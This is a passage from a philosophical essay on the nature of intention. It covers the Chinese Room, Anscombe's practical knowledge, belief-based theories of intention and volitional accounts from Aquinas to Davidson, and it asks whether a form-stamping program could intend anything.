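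He is surely right about the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the case by having the robot smash up much of Tokyo while the man follows his rules. It says he is not guilty of homicide because he is not the agent committing the acts. He is not guilty, but the reason given is doubtful. On Davidson's criterion, a person is the agent of whatever he does by doing something intentionally. The man hands out symbols intentionally, so if doing that wrecks the city, he is the agent of its destruction, though he destroys it unintentionally. He is innocent because he did not know he was doing it. He would not be the agent if the robot were itself an agent whose acts came between him and the damage, but whether the robot is an agent is the point at issue.

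On the robot, Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and that other connections might be the right kind. In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle answers that causal connections are irrelevant unless some mind represents them. That is a strong requirement, since a child can think about the hamburger in front of her without knowing anything about how light from it affects her eyes and brain. Rapaport adds that if such knowledge were necessary, a robot could also have symbols that represent where its other symbols came from.

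### Borrowed and metaphorical intentions

Searle accepts that people naturally talk as if machines had minds, and he explains this by distinguishing three ways we speak of intentionality. Intrinsic intentionality belongs to mental states in their own right. The clerk's belief that there is a triangle on the form is about the form, whether or not anyone interprets it. The triangle has only derived intentionality, because the office gives it its meaning. The third kind, which Searle later named as-if intentionality, is a metaphor rather than real intentionality. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and such metaphors come easily because we build tools to serve our purposes. Searle once asked the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that even thermostats have beliefs, what his own thermostat believed. McCarthy credited it with three beliefs, all of which Searle would count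 as metaphors: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that the temperature was fine.

We can apply the same distinction to intentions. The clerk's intention to clear his tray is intrinsic. The instruction sheet expresses the managers' intention and has none of its own. When the program tries again after a paper jam, we may say it is determined to stamp the form, but on Searle's view this is only a way of speaking. Any intentions behind the program's refusals would then belong to the people who wrote it or use it.

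The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction. He argues that we attribute beliefs and aims to people, animals and machines because doing so helps us predict their behaviour, and that nobody has intentionality of any other kind. If he is right, the program may have intentions in the same sense as the clerk, but only because the clerk has them in a weaker sense than we thought.

Fred Dretske takes a position between the two. He agrees with Searle that adding machines don't add, and that people add by using them. But he thinks genuine content comes from a history of natural selection or learning. The states of a machine that engineers built are like counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. A system that acquired its states by learning could have the right history. It therefore matters a great deal to Dretske whether the office wrote its program line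 by line or trained it on corrected decisions. Searle thinks this doesn't matter, because the result is a program either way.

### Reading a rule and executing it

Searle also argued in 1984 that computers don't follow rules the way people do. As Rapaport quotes him, people are guided by the "content or the meaning of the rule", while computers "only act in accord with certain formal procedures". This is close to the distinction between obeying a rule and conforming to it. The word "guided" makes the claim causal, since the rule's meaning has to affect what the person does.

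But the phrase about computers seems too weak. Even a dissolving sugar cube acts in accord with a rule, but no rule stored in the cube makes it dissolve. A computer's stored instruction is one of the causes of what happens, and a different instruction would usually produce a different result. Rapaport points out that even when two rules would produce the same outputs, a computer may be running one and not the other. He also sees no reason why it couldn't have information about which rule it is running and what the rule is for. Searle could reply that the instruction has its effects through its physical form and not through its meaning. Even so, the computer, unlike the sugar cube, would be following a rule in something like the thin sense in which Boghossian's calculator follows its rule for addition.

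The man in the Chinese Room follows rules by Searle's own test, because the meaning of his English instructions guides him. Yet Searle says that, as far as the Chinese is concerned, the man simply behaves like a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, unlike a computer, the man recognises that a symbol has a certain shape and that a certain rule therefore applies. Nothing in a computer literally reads the data or knows what a symbol is. Millions of transistors change state, and we interpret the changes as operations on symbols.

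The Chinese Room can probably survive this as an argument about understanding. The man has the program and also understands its rules, yet he still knows no Chinese. Fodor later objected that the man isn't really running the program, because in a genuine case each symbol must directly cause the next step, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. It seems odd to say that someone who carries out every step of a program fails to run it because he does so on purpose.

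The difference matters more for action. The man in the room reads each symbol and means to do what the rule says, so his intentions are partly what gets the program from one step to the next. A computer moves between steps without any such intentions, so the man's matching symbols on purpose is no evidence that a processor does. The man also doesn't answer questions on purpose, but this doesn't show that a computer couldn't, because he is an intermediary who doesn't know what the symbols mean, and the computer has no such intermediary.

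John Haugeland, another American philosopher, argues that the processor does understand its instructions. In his view, we can make sense of a processor as executing a program only if we take it to respond to the instructions as meaningful. It would then be in the same position as the man, who understands the rules but not the data. But we observe only that certain codes reliably have certain effects, as the designers intended, and it is hard to see why that should count as understanding. Most of Searle's critics don't need Haugeland's claim. They can agree that the processor understands nothing, and look for contents in the organisation of the whole system and its connections with the world. They would have to look for an intention there too, since nobody expects to find the clerk's intention to clear his tray in a single neuron.

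## Intention as knowledge or belief about one's own action

On the crudest cognitive account, an intention is a set of propositions that an agent knows and follows. A clerk intends to stamp a form because he knows that he must stamp every form marked with a triangle, knows that this form has one, and acts accordingly. A program that stores the rule and a record of the triangle seems to have an intention in the same sense.

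But the clerk's supervisor knows the same two things and doesn't intend to stamp anything, and the clerk would still know them if he were on strike. The account depends entirely on the word "follows," and Ryle's and Carroll's regresses showed that following a rule can't consist in knowing one more proposition.

Serious cognitive accounts of intention require the agent to know or believe that he is doing something, or is going to do it, and why. They also require this knowledge or belief to have a special source or a special effect. A clerk's supervisor can also know that the clerk is stamping a form, but the supervisor finds out by looking, and his knowledge doesn't cause the stamping.

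### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe pointed out that people can say what they are doing without looking. The clerk could sign his name with his eyes shut and still know that he was signing it. She called this practical knowledge and placed it in a wider class of things that people know about themselves without observation. That class also includes things nobody does on purpose, such as the way the body sometimes jerks as one falls asleep.

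Practical knowledge therefore also involves Anscombe's question "Why?". Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has not answered the question in her sense, because he has given a cause of his movement and not a reason for it. A man who says he is drumming his fingers "for no particular reason" does accept her question, but has no reason to offer. Anscombe thought that this could not always be everyone's answer, because then there would be no such thing as intentional action.

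Usually the answers form a series. The clerk is moving his arm to bring down the stamp, bringing down the stamp to mark the form, and marking the form to clear his tray. Each describes what he is doing now, and each after the first gives the intention with which he does the one before. He also has to think the steps are connected. If he accepts that stamping forms will not clear the tray, because stamped forms go back to the bottom of it, he can't go on saying he is stamping them to clear it.

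Anscombe claims only that the clerk's knowledge of what he is doing goes beyond what observation supports. He still looks at the forms, and he would notice if the ink ran out. Her most extreme case is a man who directs a building project without seeing it, and who knows what is going on at the site because he has given the orders. But the builders might ignore him and go home at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention finds it unclear whether Anscombe thought that he would then still have knowledge of a kind. Ozaltun argues that practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens, whereas many readers treat it as in some way independent of events. On Ozaltun's reading, the director presumably doesn't know what is going on at his site. This seems more natural, but it makes it harder to explain how he could have known without observation on the days when the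 builders did follow his orders.

### The shopper's list and the detective's

Anscombe used a shopping list to explain what is practical about practical knowledge. A man goes round a shop with a list, putting things in his basket, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If all goes well, the two lists are identical. Suppose, however, that both lists include rye bread but the basket contains a white loaf. The detective's list is mistaken, and he should cross out "rye". The shopper would correct nothing by crossing out "rye" on his own list, because his mistake is in what he put in the basket. Anscombe described this mistake as "not one of judgment but of performance".

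The clerk's knowledge of what he is doing resembles the shopper's list, because he corrects a mismatch by changing what he does. If he accidentally stamps the desk, he then stamps the form rather than concluding that he must have been stamping the desk. His supervisor, who is keeping a tally, has to change the tally if it doesn't match what the clerk did.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list has to fit the basket, whereas the basket has to fit the shopper's list. Anscombe allowed an exception for failures that come from a false belief about the means. If the shopper went to a shop that sells no rye bread, at least part of his mistake was one of judgement. Frost (2012) goes further and calls direction of fit hopeless, because it makes thinking and acting look like mirror images despite asymmetries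 between them that can't be removed. The shopping list does seem to leave something out. So far it gives us only a standard for telling whether the list or the basket is at fault when they disagree, and doesn't explain how anything gets into the basket.

### Believing that one will do it

Anscombe may have thought that intention and belief are quite different, even though both can amount to knowledge. Many later philosophers have explained intention in terms of belief. According to weak cognitivism, intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. According to strong cognitivism, intending to do something is itself a kind of belief that one will do it. The weak thesis is compatible with the view that intention also requires a desire or a decision, so even someone with a volitional account could accept it. On the strong thesis, specifying the kind of belief fully explains what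 an intention is.

The best-known evidence that intention is connected with belief comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who noticed in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* illustrates this with a conversation about a party. Someone says she intends to go, her friend answers that he'll see her there, and she replies that she may not go. Her reply is odd in the same way it would be if she had first said she believed she would go.

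Davidson suggested that when someone says she intends to do something, "it may be the saying, not the intention, that implies belief" that she will do it. If she tells a friend her plan, she invites him to rely on it, which she shouldn't do if she doubts she will carry it out, but she could still have the plan despite her doubts. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing* (2018), reply that people normally express an intention with a plain assertion, such as "I'm going to the party", just as they express a belief about what they will do. They take this as evidence that the intention and the belief are one state.

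Their own view of the words "I intend" is awkward for Grice, however. They think "I intend to go", like "I believe it's raining", suggests that the speaker isn't quite sure. Their character Annie says she intends to go to a party but isn't sure she will, because she may end up watching Netflix, and this doesn't sound odd. If they are right, "I'm going, but I might not" is the sentence that always sounds wrong. It would sound wrong on any view, because the speaker asserts something and immediately takes it back. Grice's observation is therefore fairly weak evidence that intending involves belief.

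### What turns a belief into an intention

People have many beliefs about their own future that are not intentions. Marušić and Schwenkler borrow Anscombe's example of someone who says "I am going to fail this exam". One student might say this because he hasn't studied and the evidence points that way, and another because he has decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone. On their view, both students believe they will fail, but only the second intends to, because he believes it in light of considerations that make failing seem worthwhile. If the exam turns out to be easy, the first student should stop expecting to fail, while the second can take more care to get the answers wrong.

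The view that intention is a kind of belief can explain how people usually settle what they are going to do. Daniel, who has been invited to a wedding, works out whether he will attend by considering whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he ought to be there, not by studying his past attendance at weddings. When he has decided whether to go, he also has his answer to whether he will go. If the intention and the belief are the same state, he doesn't need to infer one from the other.

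The American philosopher Gilbert Harman had earlier called intentions conclusions of practical reasoning. One objection is that people sometimes form intentions on the spur of the moment, without reasoning. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that a belief can rest on practical reasons without conscious deliberation, even when the person's only answer to "Why?" is "For no reason". Harman later changed his account to focus on what the belief does rather than where it comes from. On this version, which Kieran Setiya also defends, an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do that can guide and motivate the action.

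David Velleman proposed a mechanism for this in 1989. He defined intentions as self-fulfilling expectations that arise from a desire for their fulfilment and represent themselves as doing so. He held that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. If the clerk expects to turn left at the end of the corridor, turning left will satisfy this desire, while turning right will leave him puzzled about himself. This gives him a motive to do what he expects to do. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim or disposition below the level of the person's own desires.

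Michael Bratman, whose own theory treats intentions as plans, objected that the desire for self-knowledge would give us a motive to fulfil far too many of our beliefs about what we will do. If I expect to trip over the next step or mispronounce a word, I should have the same motive to do so. Velleman's definition doesn't count these expectations as intentions, since they don't arise from a desire for their fulfilment. But the general desire for self-knowledge should still give me a motive to fulfil them, and I don't seem to have one.

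Grice's objection about evidence applies to all these theories. On these theories, if the clerk decides on Sunday to clear his tray on Monday, he thereby comes to believe that he will clear it, because he has decided to and not because he has found evidence. Grice said that this would make a decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He thought that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and their knowledge of their abilities. If so, the state of their will cannot already contain the belief.

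Harman and Velleman reply that the clerk will have enough evidence as soon as he has formed his intention, because he knows what he intends and knows that his intentions usually work. Critics say that this would also license a leap of faith. A man at the edge of a chasm, with no evidence that he can jump it, might know that he would succeed if he believed he would. Setiya answers that we may form such beliefs without prior evidence when we know how to do the thing. The clerk knows how to clear a tray, whereas the man at the chasm may have no idea how to jump that far. This seems a better reply, though it makes the belief depend on a practical ability that the cognitive account hasn't explained.

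### From beliefs about the end to the means

Suppose the clerk intends to clear his tray by Friday and knows that he can't do it without staying late on Thursday. If he neither forms an intention to stay late nor gives up on clearing the tray, he is being irrational. Philosophers call the requirement he breaks means-end coherence. Harman, Setiya and others have argued that it follows from requirements on belief, and weak cognitivism is enough to start the derivation:

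1. He intends to clear the tray, so he believes that he will clear it.
2. He believes that he will clear it only if he stays late.
3. He believes that he will stay late only if he intends to.
4. From 1 and 2, he should believe that he will stay late.
5. From 3 and 4, he should believe that he intends to stay late.

In symbols, with E for clearing the tray, M for staying late and I for his intending to stay late, he believes E, E → M and M → I. These together imply M and I. If he also believes that he has no intention of staying late, his beliefs contradict one another. He can remove the contradiction by forming the intention or by giving up the plan to clear the tray, which are just the options that means-end coherence leaves him. (If he has no view about whether he intends to stay late, nothing is inconsistent yet, and the derivation also needs the principle that people should believe the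 obvious and relevant consequences of what they believe.)

Bratman objected that Step 5 shows only that the clerk believes he intends to stay late, and he could believe this without intending it. He might have told everyone that he means to stay, and sincerely think so, without having settled on it. His beliefs about the tray, Thursday and himself would be consistent, even though the one about himself is false. He would still be failing to take the means to his end, and the derivation can't explain what is wrong with him.

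A strong cognitivist could answer that if he believes he will stay late, he does intend it, because the intention is just a belief. But that holds only if he believes it for practical reasons. He might instead predict it because a full tray has always kept him late. His beliefs would be consistent either way, so consistency gives him no reason to have the practical belief rather than the prediction.

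The same steps apply to ends the clerk doesn't have. Suppose he predicts, with regret, that he will eat a whole tin of biscuits tonight. He knows he will have to open the tin, and that he will open it only if he intends to. To be consistent, he must believe that at some point tonight he will intend to open it. He need not yet intend to open it, and he isn't irrational if he hopes he won't.

Marušić and Schwenkler don't rely on this derivation. They agree that the coherence of intentions doesn't follow from the coherence of beliefs, and argue instead from the requirement that intentions be consistent with beliefs. We can imagine rain while believing that the sun is out, because what we imagine doesn't have to be true, but we can't rationally intend to be in Paris in February while believing that we will be in New York all month. They infer that truth is a standard for intentions, as it is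 for beliefs. But the requirement could also hold because a plan that conflicts with the facts as we see them is useless, whatever sort of state an intention is. Strong cognitivism can at least survive the failure of the derivation, though it loses one of its attractions.

### The carbon copier and the forgetful cyclist

Davidson's counterexample to the weak thesis is a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He presses hard on the stack of paper but doubts that the marks are reaching the bottom. If they are, he is intentionally making ten copies, but he doesn't know or even believe that he is; "all he knows is that he is trying". Setiya gives a case that leaves no result to inspect afterwards. Someone recovering from paralysis tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic, and succeeds without believing that he has.

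Harman and Velleman reply that such people intend only to try. Archer, in *Trying Cognitivism*, defends this reply against John Brunero, who argued that it saves the belief condition only by making it useless for the explanations that cognitivists want from it. A simpler objection is that if the copier intended only to try, he has done everything he intended even when the tenth sheet comes out blank. He would surely disagree. The reply also doesn't fit Bratman's case of a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubts that he will even try, because he knows he will probably go into autopilot once he is on his bike.

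Marušić and Schwenkler say that the doubtful agent has only a partial intention, which matches a partial belief. Annie's intention to go to the party is partial because she hasn't fully made up her mind. Petra, who intends to fly to Paris, has made up her mind, but there may be an airline strike. They take her intention to be conditional. She intends to fly if there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly in that case. A good but imperfect basketball player intends to score if he doesn't shoot wrongly. The copier would presumably believe that he will make ten copies if he presses properly and the marks go through.

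This works well for Petra, because a strike is a definite event she can plan around, but less well for the basketball player. "I will score unless I shoot wrongly" comes close to "I will score unless I miss", which anyone can believe about any shot, so it is hard to see how believing it could make the shot an attempt to score.

Another reply distinguishes doing something from having done it. A man can be crossing the road even if a car hits him before he reaches the other side. Michael Thompson argues that the copier similarly knows he is making ten copies, because he is engaged in making them, whether or not his writing goes through to every sheet the first time. This is persuasive if he can check the bottom sheet and go over the letters again. It helps less if he has only one chance, and it doesn't obviously help with the cyclist, whose doubt is about the future.

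The copier seems to show that people can do something intentionally without believing that they are succeeding. Setiya suggests a much weaker but plausible claim, that forming an intention makes people more confident than they would otherwise be. Still, the copier is not ignorant about the copies in the way that the clerk is ignorant about pensions. If someone asked why he was making ten copies, he would say that he hoped he was and explain what they were for, rather than say that he wasn't aware of it. A cognitive account can therefore drop the belief in success and still require the agent to have some idea of what he is doing.

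### Predicting a lapse

The opposite problem is that an agent can believe he will do something without intending to do it. The clerk knows from experience that by four o'clock on a Friday he stops checking smudged triangles, and he correctly believes that he will do so today. Marušić and Schwenkler can call this belief a prediction, because he bases it on past Fridays and not on anything good he sees in carelessness. They think it would be bad faith, in Sartre's sense, for someone to treat his own conduct purely as a matter for evidence when it is still up to him.

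Theories that define an intention by its effects have more difficulty here. Expecting to lapse may discourage the clerk from making an effort, so the belief may help to bring the lapse about, but it doesn't guide him towards it. If a fire drill left him wide awake at four, he wouldn't look for another way to become careless. But the student who intends to fail his exam would look for another way to fail if his first plan didn't work. To count as an intention, a belief therefore has to cause what it represents and also keep the agent adjusting what he does until it comes true.

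Side effects raise a similar question. Petra believes that her flight to Paris will contribute to global warming, just as firmly as she believes that she will fly. Marušić and Schwenkler say that she intends only to fly, because flying is her means of getting to Paris, while polluting has no place in her order of means and ends.

Another objection to strong cognitivism is that intending to do something motivates a person in a way that merely believing she will do it does not. Marušić and Schwenkler illustrate this by adapting a case of Sarah Paul's, in which Anna Karenina reviews the reasons against her affair and decides to end it. Somebody who knew how strong her passion was would say that she won't even try. So Anna might seem to believe, on the basis of practical reasons, that she will end the affair, without being set on ending it. They answer that she probably doesn't believe it either,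 since her other plans don't treat the end of the affair as settled. *Intention as Belief* (2021) presents a similar view, that a strong belief of this kind itself constitutes a real tendency to act as one intends. These answers defend strong cognitivism by counting a good deal of commitment as part of belief. A defender of the will might reply that this commitment is what he meant by the will.

### A program that forecasts its own output

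Suppose the pensions office adds a module to its program. Before each form reaches the stamp, the module predicts either "stamp" or "pass", and it is never wrong. If an intention were just an accurate representation of one's own next action, the program would now have intentions. But the program would stamp the same forms without the module. In this respect, the module's forecasts are like the supervisor's knowledge of what the clerk will do.

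The office could build the module with a second camera and have it learn to predict the stamp from past cases, which would put it in the detective's position. Or the module could read the command already waiting in the queue, without needing to observe the stamp. This looks more like self-knowledge, but another program's module could read the same queue through a cable and know as much. To have practical knowledge, the program would have to represent the stamping as something it is doing itself, and access to the queue doesn't show that it does.

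Suppose the engineers connect the stamp to the forecast. When the module records "stamp", the stamp comes down, and if the paper jams, the machine tries again until the form matches the record. The record now brings about what it represents, and a mismatch is corrected in the world rather than in the record, as with the shopper's list. But a thermostat also keeps the heating on until the room matches its setting, and few people would call the setting a belief about how warm the room will be. The record may likewise have become a command instead of a forecast.

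A belief that is also an intention has to produce the action and inform the agent's other plans. The program's record would do both if the program relied on the "stamp" entries to order ink, or to tell another office how many refusals to expect, as well as to stamp. Petra's belief that she will be in Paris does the same when she books a bicycle tour to Versailles. Such a record is probably as close as a simple machine can come to the effects that Harman and Setiya require, if its records count as beliefs. Searle would say that they don't, because their intentionality is only derived.

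The machine would also have to act on only some of the entries in the file. If it carried out every entry, a forecast that the paper would jam could make the paper jam, and that forecast should not count as an intention to jam the paper. The entries it acts on would have to come from a source that distinguishes them from ordinary predictions. On Marušić and Schwenkler's account, that source is reasoning about what is worth doing.

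It is easy to make a program print a line such as "stamping form 212 because it has a triangle". The line may correctly state the cause, but the module could equally well print the cause of a jam. A planning program would come closer to giving a reason. It could store the goal of an empty tray, work out that stamping form 212 is a step towards it, and therefore record that it will stamp the form. Anscombe's point about means and ends gives us a way to check whether the program is reporting its reason. If the engineers delete the goal, or change its data to show that stamped forms return to the tray, the program should stop forecasting that it will stamp in order to clear the tray. If it still prints that forecast, it wasn't reporting its reason.

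Even the planning program, which has a stored goal and calculates how to reach it, may not find an empty tray worthwhile. This is the most plausible reason it fails Marušić and Schwenkler's condition, though the clerk's reason, that the sheet tells him to, hardly amounts to a vision of the good either. The program also fails Velleman's original definition, because it has no desire for its expectations to come true. Velleman's later version requires only a built-in aim, which an engineer could perhaps supply.

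None of these conditions requires the program to know what the triangle means, and the clerk doesn't know either. He knows without looking that he is stamping forms, and he can say why. If the stamp slips, he corrects the form rather than his belief about what he was doing. On every version of the cognitive account except perhaps the crudest, that is enough for him to stamp intentionally. He doesn't intend to refuse the woman her pension, because he has no idea that he is refusing it.

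When his colleague tells him what the stamp does, he comes to believe that he will refuse someone a pension by stamping the next form. If any belief about what he was going to do counted as an intention, he would now intend the refusal. On Marušić and Schwenkler's account, he only foresees it. He believes it because of what his colleague said, and refusing pensions is not his means of clearing the tray. If the office changed its rules so that stamped forms were approvals, he would keep stamping and wouldn't look for another way to refuse the pension. He may still be refusing it intentionally, like the man who knowingly pumps poisoned water, but if so, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. The engineers could add "this stamp refuses a pension" to the program's records. This would make the program's forecast more complete, but the program would not intend the refusal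 unless refusing pensions were also one of its goals or a means to one.

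## Intention as assent and will

A clerk may know exactly what his stamp does and think it a good idea to stamp the next form, without having decided to do so. On a volitional account of intention, he still lacks an act of the will. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave a classic statement of this view in *Of Intention*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*.

Aquinas holds that intention is an act of the will rather than the intellect. To intend is to tend towards something, and in a human being the will sets everything else moving towards an end. There is a fair case for the intellect, because intending involves directing things towards an end, and directing is the work of reason. In Aquinas's account, reason does have to act first, by proposing the end and putting the means in order. He compares this to the way our eyes show us where to go before our bodies take us there.

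Intending is also more than wanting. A sick man can want to be healthy, but he intends to be healthy only if he wills to become so by some means, even if he hasn't settled on the means yet. When the man takes medicine to become healthy, Aquinas counts his willing the medicine and his intending health as a single movement of the will.

Aquinas also asks whether animals without reason can intend an end, and distinguishes two senses of intending. In one sense, a thing intends an end when something else moves it towards that end, as an archer sends an arrow to a target or instinct moves an animal towards food. In the proper sense, to intend is to direct a movement to an end, as the archer does, and only reason can do that. In *Question 13. Choice*, another part of the *Summa* in New Advent's online edition, he says much the same about clocks and "all engines put together by the art of man", whose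 movements are orderly because their makers had reason.

Aquinas also considers a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads, sniffs at two of the roads, and runs down the third without sniffing. The hound seems to have reasoned by elimination, but Aquinas credits its cleverness to God, who designed it. His evidence is that animals of the same kind always act alike. This is a poor test, because a program that uses random numbers can act differently from its copies without choosing anything.

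The clerk resembles both the archer and the arrow. Aquinas says that an architect, by giving orders, moves other people towards what he intends, and the pensions managers do the same by writing the clerk's instructions. The managers aim at refusals and he doesn't, so in refusing pensions he is like their arrow. But he is like the archer in directing his own arm to follow the instructions. A planning program that works out which forms to stamp in order to empty the tray is harder to place. It arranges steps towards an end that engineers gave it. The managers also gave the clerk his end, so the program must differ from him in some other way, perhaps in that he could have turned his end down.

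### Consent and assent

In New Advent's *Question 15. Consent*, Aquinas discusses how people take up a course of action. A person grasps an end, wants it, works out possible means, and consents to those that seem suitable. If several seem suitable, he consents to each and then chooses one. Consent requires control over one's own wanting. A stick can touch a stone, but only someone who can move the stick can apply it to the stone. Similarly, an animal's appetite moves towards food without the animal applying it, whereas a person can apply his appetite to a thing or not. Aquinas holds that even a man who acts from passion can refrain from following it.

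People often use "consent" and "assent" interchangeably. Aquinas thinks consent belongs more properly to the will, which moves towards the thing itself, and assent to the intellect, which keeps a certain distance from it. On this usage, a person roughly assents to a claim and consents to a plan.

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, made a single act of assent do both jobs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on Stoicism, they thought that a human action involves

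1. an impression, for example that this slice of cake is fitting to eat,
2. assent to the impression, which means accepting it as true, and
3. an impulse to eat the cake.

Adamo and Lombardi (2023), in *Hormē*, call it a long-standing problem whether impulse comes before or after assent. But the Stoics held that adults never act without assenting, and argued that sceptics who suspended judgement about everything would be unable to do anything. They thought that animals and young children, however, have impulses without assent.

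In *Psychological Disease and Action-Guiding Impressions in Early Stoicism*, Shogry stresses that, for the Stoics, a person assents only to the propositional content of an impression. Offered a glass of Merlot at breakfast, a lover of wine reaches for it because she accepts that it is fitting to drink. She couldn't assent to the glass itself, or to her thirst. Shogry argues that a lover of money wouldn't even form the impression that the wine is fitting to drink, so people's characters affect which propositions occur to them as well as which they accept.

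This neatly explains why the clerk doesn't refuse pensions intentionally. He accepts the proposal to stamp a form with a triangle on it. The proposal to refuse a woman her pension never occurs to him, so he can't have accepted it.

Stoic assent is hard to classify as cognitive or volitional. When a person assents to an impression that prompts an impulse, she judges that an act is appropriate, so the encyclopedia calls the theory a strong form of "motivational cognitivism". But assent also seems volitional, because she can give or withhold this judgement, and she acts when she gives it.

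The Stoics held both that assent is in our power and that earlier causes determine everything that happens. Cicero reports in *de Fato* how Chrysippus, the third head of the school, reconciled the two. A cylinder won't start rolling down a slope until somebody pushes it, but it rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, an impression starts the process, but whether a person assents depends on what she is like. Given its shape and the push, the cylinder has to roll, so Chrysippus wasn't claiming that the same person could have withheld assent in exactly the same circumstances. Aquinas seems to require more. He says that people do not choose from necessity, because reason can see something good both in acting and in not acting.

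### Volitions, decisions and endorsed thoughts

Several modern philosophers have looked for a more definite mental event at the start of an action. Ryle's 1949 attack made volitions unfashionable, but Zhu notes in *Intention and Volition* (2004) that interest has revived somewhat since the 1970s. Hugh McCann and Carl Ginet both treat a volition as the first stage of an action. When the clerk brings down his stamp, he wills to move his arm, and normally the arm moves as a result.

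The psychologist William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in one arm. With his eyes closed, the patient tried to raise it while somebody held it down, and when he looked, he was astonished that it hadn't moved. He had apparently done something, and because his arm had stayed still, defenders of volitions say that what he did was mental. McCann holds that a volition is a kind of thinking that is also an action in its own right. Ginet holds that a volition concerns only the movement the person is making at that moment, and that it counts as an action because it feels to the person as if she is making it happen.

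Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele replied in 1992 that trying can explain everything that philosophers used volitions to explain. James's patient tried to raise his arm, and it is hard to see what more we explain by adding that he also performed an act of will.

Mele does accept another momentary mental act, deciding. On his account, people decide when they are unsure what to do, and in deciding they form an intention. But they also intend many things they never decided on. Mele unlocks his office door in the morning without deciding to, because on an ordinary morning there is nothing to settle. Similarly, the clerk may have decided on his first day to follow the sheet without deciding anything about form 212.

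The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, whose account Lynne Rudder Baker later used to argue that computers cannot act, held that intending is a way of thinking. To intend to stay late is to think "I shall stay late" endorsingly, which means adopting the thought and not merely having it in mind. The thought presents staying late as something for the thinker to do, so it can be well or badly supported but not true or false. Castañeda did not regard it as a prediction, or even as a proposition. It also has to be in the first person. A clerk who reads that the man at desk nine is to stay late, but has forgotten that he sits at desk nine, can approve of the arrangement without intending to stay.

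Davidson's later account identifies intending with "an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention. The clerk may judge that staying late is desirable in so far as it would clear his tray, and undesirable in so far as he would miss his train. He intends to stay when he judges that staying is desirable without qualification; neither of the qualified judgements is an intention. Davidson added that nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible, and that when an action is brief, the judgement may be the action itself.

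### What an intention expresses and what it causes

Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, says that a state needs two functions to be a full intention. Its executive function is to start an action and guide it to completion. Its volitive function is to sum up what the person wants, given her wishes, feelings and beliefs about the options. If our intentions had no executive function, we could only watch the world and wish it were different. Without the volitive function, something in us would still control our bodies, but we would only "act" like robots.

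Sometimes a person loses one of the functions. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may set himself to lift a hand and be unable to move it. Lumer is inclined to call this an intention anyway, because it belongs to a kind of state that used to work. But he denies that imaginary creatures created only to serve, as in *Brave New World*, have intentions. When a master says "Do this!", they immediately go into a state that makes them do it, whatever they themselves care about.

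This seems too strong. If one of these servants is pouring tea, it may be able to explain that its master wants some, and by Anscombe's test it would then be pouring the tea intentionally. Lumer says he wants a definition of intention that captures what is valuable about it, which is that it lets people shape the world as they would like it to be. The servants lack this ability, but that is not a very good reason to deny that they pour tea intentionally.

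The clerk also does what he is told. But he took the job for the money, and he would rather follow the sheet than lose his post. His stamping therefore expresses something he wants, even though he has no interest in triangles.

The two functions might also belong to separate states. Mele holds that judging an act best normally causes an intention to do it. The judgement would then sum up what the person wants, and the intention would produce the action. Lumer objects that the intention would be superfluous, since the judgement could control the action directly, and evolution seldom preserves superfluous features. But people sometimes have to act when they judge no option best, and sometimes judge one option best and take another.

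### Equal options and weakness of will

Buridan's donkey, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, stands hungry between two bales of hay that are equally appetising and equally far away. If it can move only towards whatever it judges best, it will starve. A person faced with two such portions of food would just take one. He may know everything about both portions and still have to settle on one. A defender of the will can say that he does this by willing and not by finding something out.

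Bratman used such cases against Davidson. If an all-out judgement ranks an act above the alternatives, nobody could intend to take the left portion while knowing the right one was just as good. If the man instead had to judge only that taking the left portion was no worse than taking the right, he would judge the same about the right portion. He would then intend to take each of them, even if he knew he could have only one.

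Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson by suggesting that the man can drift, without meaning to, until he is slightly nearer to one portion and prefers it for that reason. Aquinas gave a similar answer, which is surprising from a defender of the will. He said that the man can consider some respect in which one portion is better, and that his will then inclines to it. These answers don't work for options that are too different to rank. If someone can't say whether a career in law or in music would be better, a slightly higher salary in law probably won't settle the matter.

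Equal options are less of a problem for the view that an intention is a belief about what one will do. The man can believe that he will take the left portion without thinking it better. But on Marušić and Schwenkler's version, he must believe this in light of considerations that make taking it worthwhile, and those considerations also support taking the right portion. A natural explanation is that he believes he will take the left one because he has already picked it. Still, picking may not require a special act of will. A program can break a tie by taking the first item on its list, and the man may simply reach out with the hand he normally uses.

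Weakness of will is the opposite case: a person judges one option best but takes another. A smoker concludes that he ought to quit, then lights another cigarette on purpose. If intending an act were the same as judging it best, he would intend to quit.

Davidson replied that the smoker makes two judgements. He judges that quitting is better given everything he thinks relevant, but he also judges unconditionally that smoking is better. These don't contradict each other, because facts he hasn't thought about might favour smoking. Some Stoics apparently held that a person in this position switches rapidly between opposite judgements. The smoker could fairly protest that he knew all along, unconditionally, that he shouldn't be smoking. Few philosophers have accepted Davidson's explanation.

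However, the smoker is a problem only for theories that equate intention with a judgement about what is good. He knows that he is smoking and can say why, so an account like Anscombe's has no trouble with him. Another kind of weakness is a problem for accounts based on the will. Someone can firmly resolve to get out of bed and then stay there, so making up one's mind doesn't guarantee the act either.

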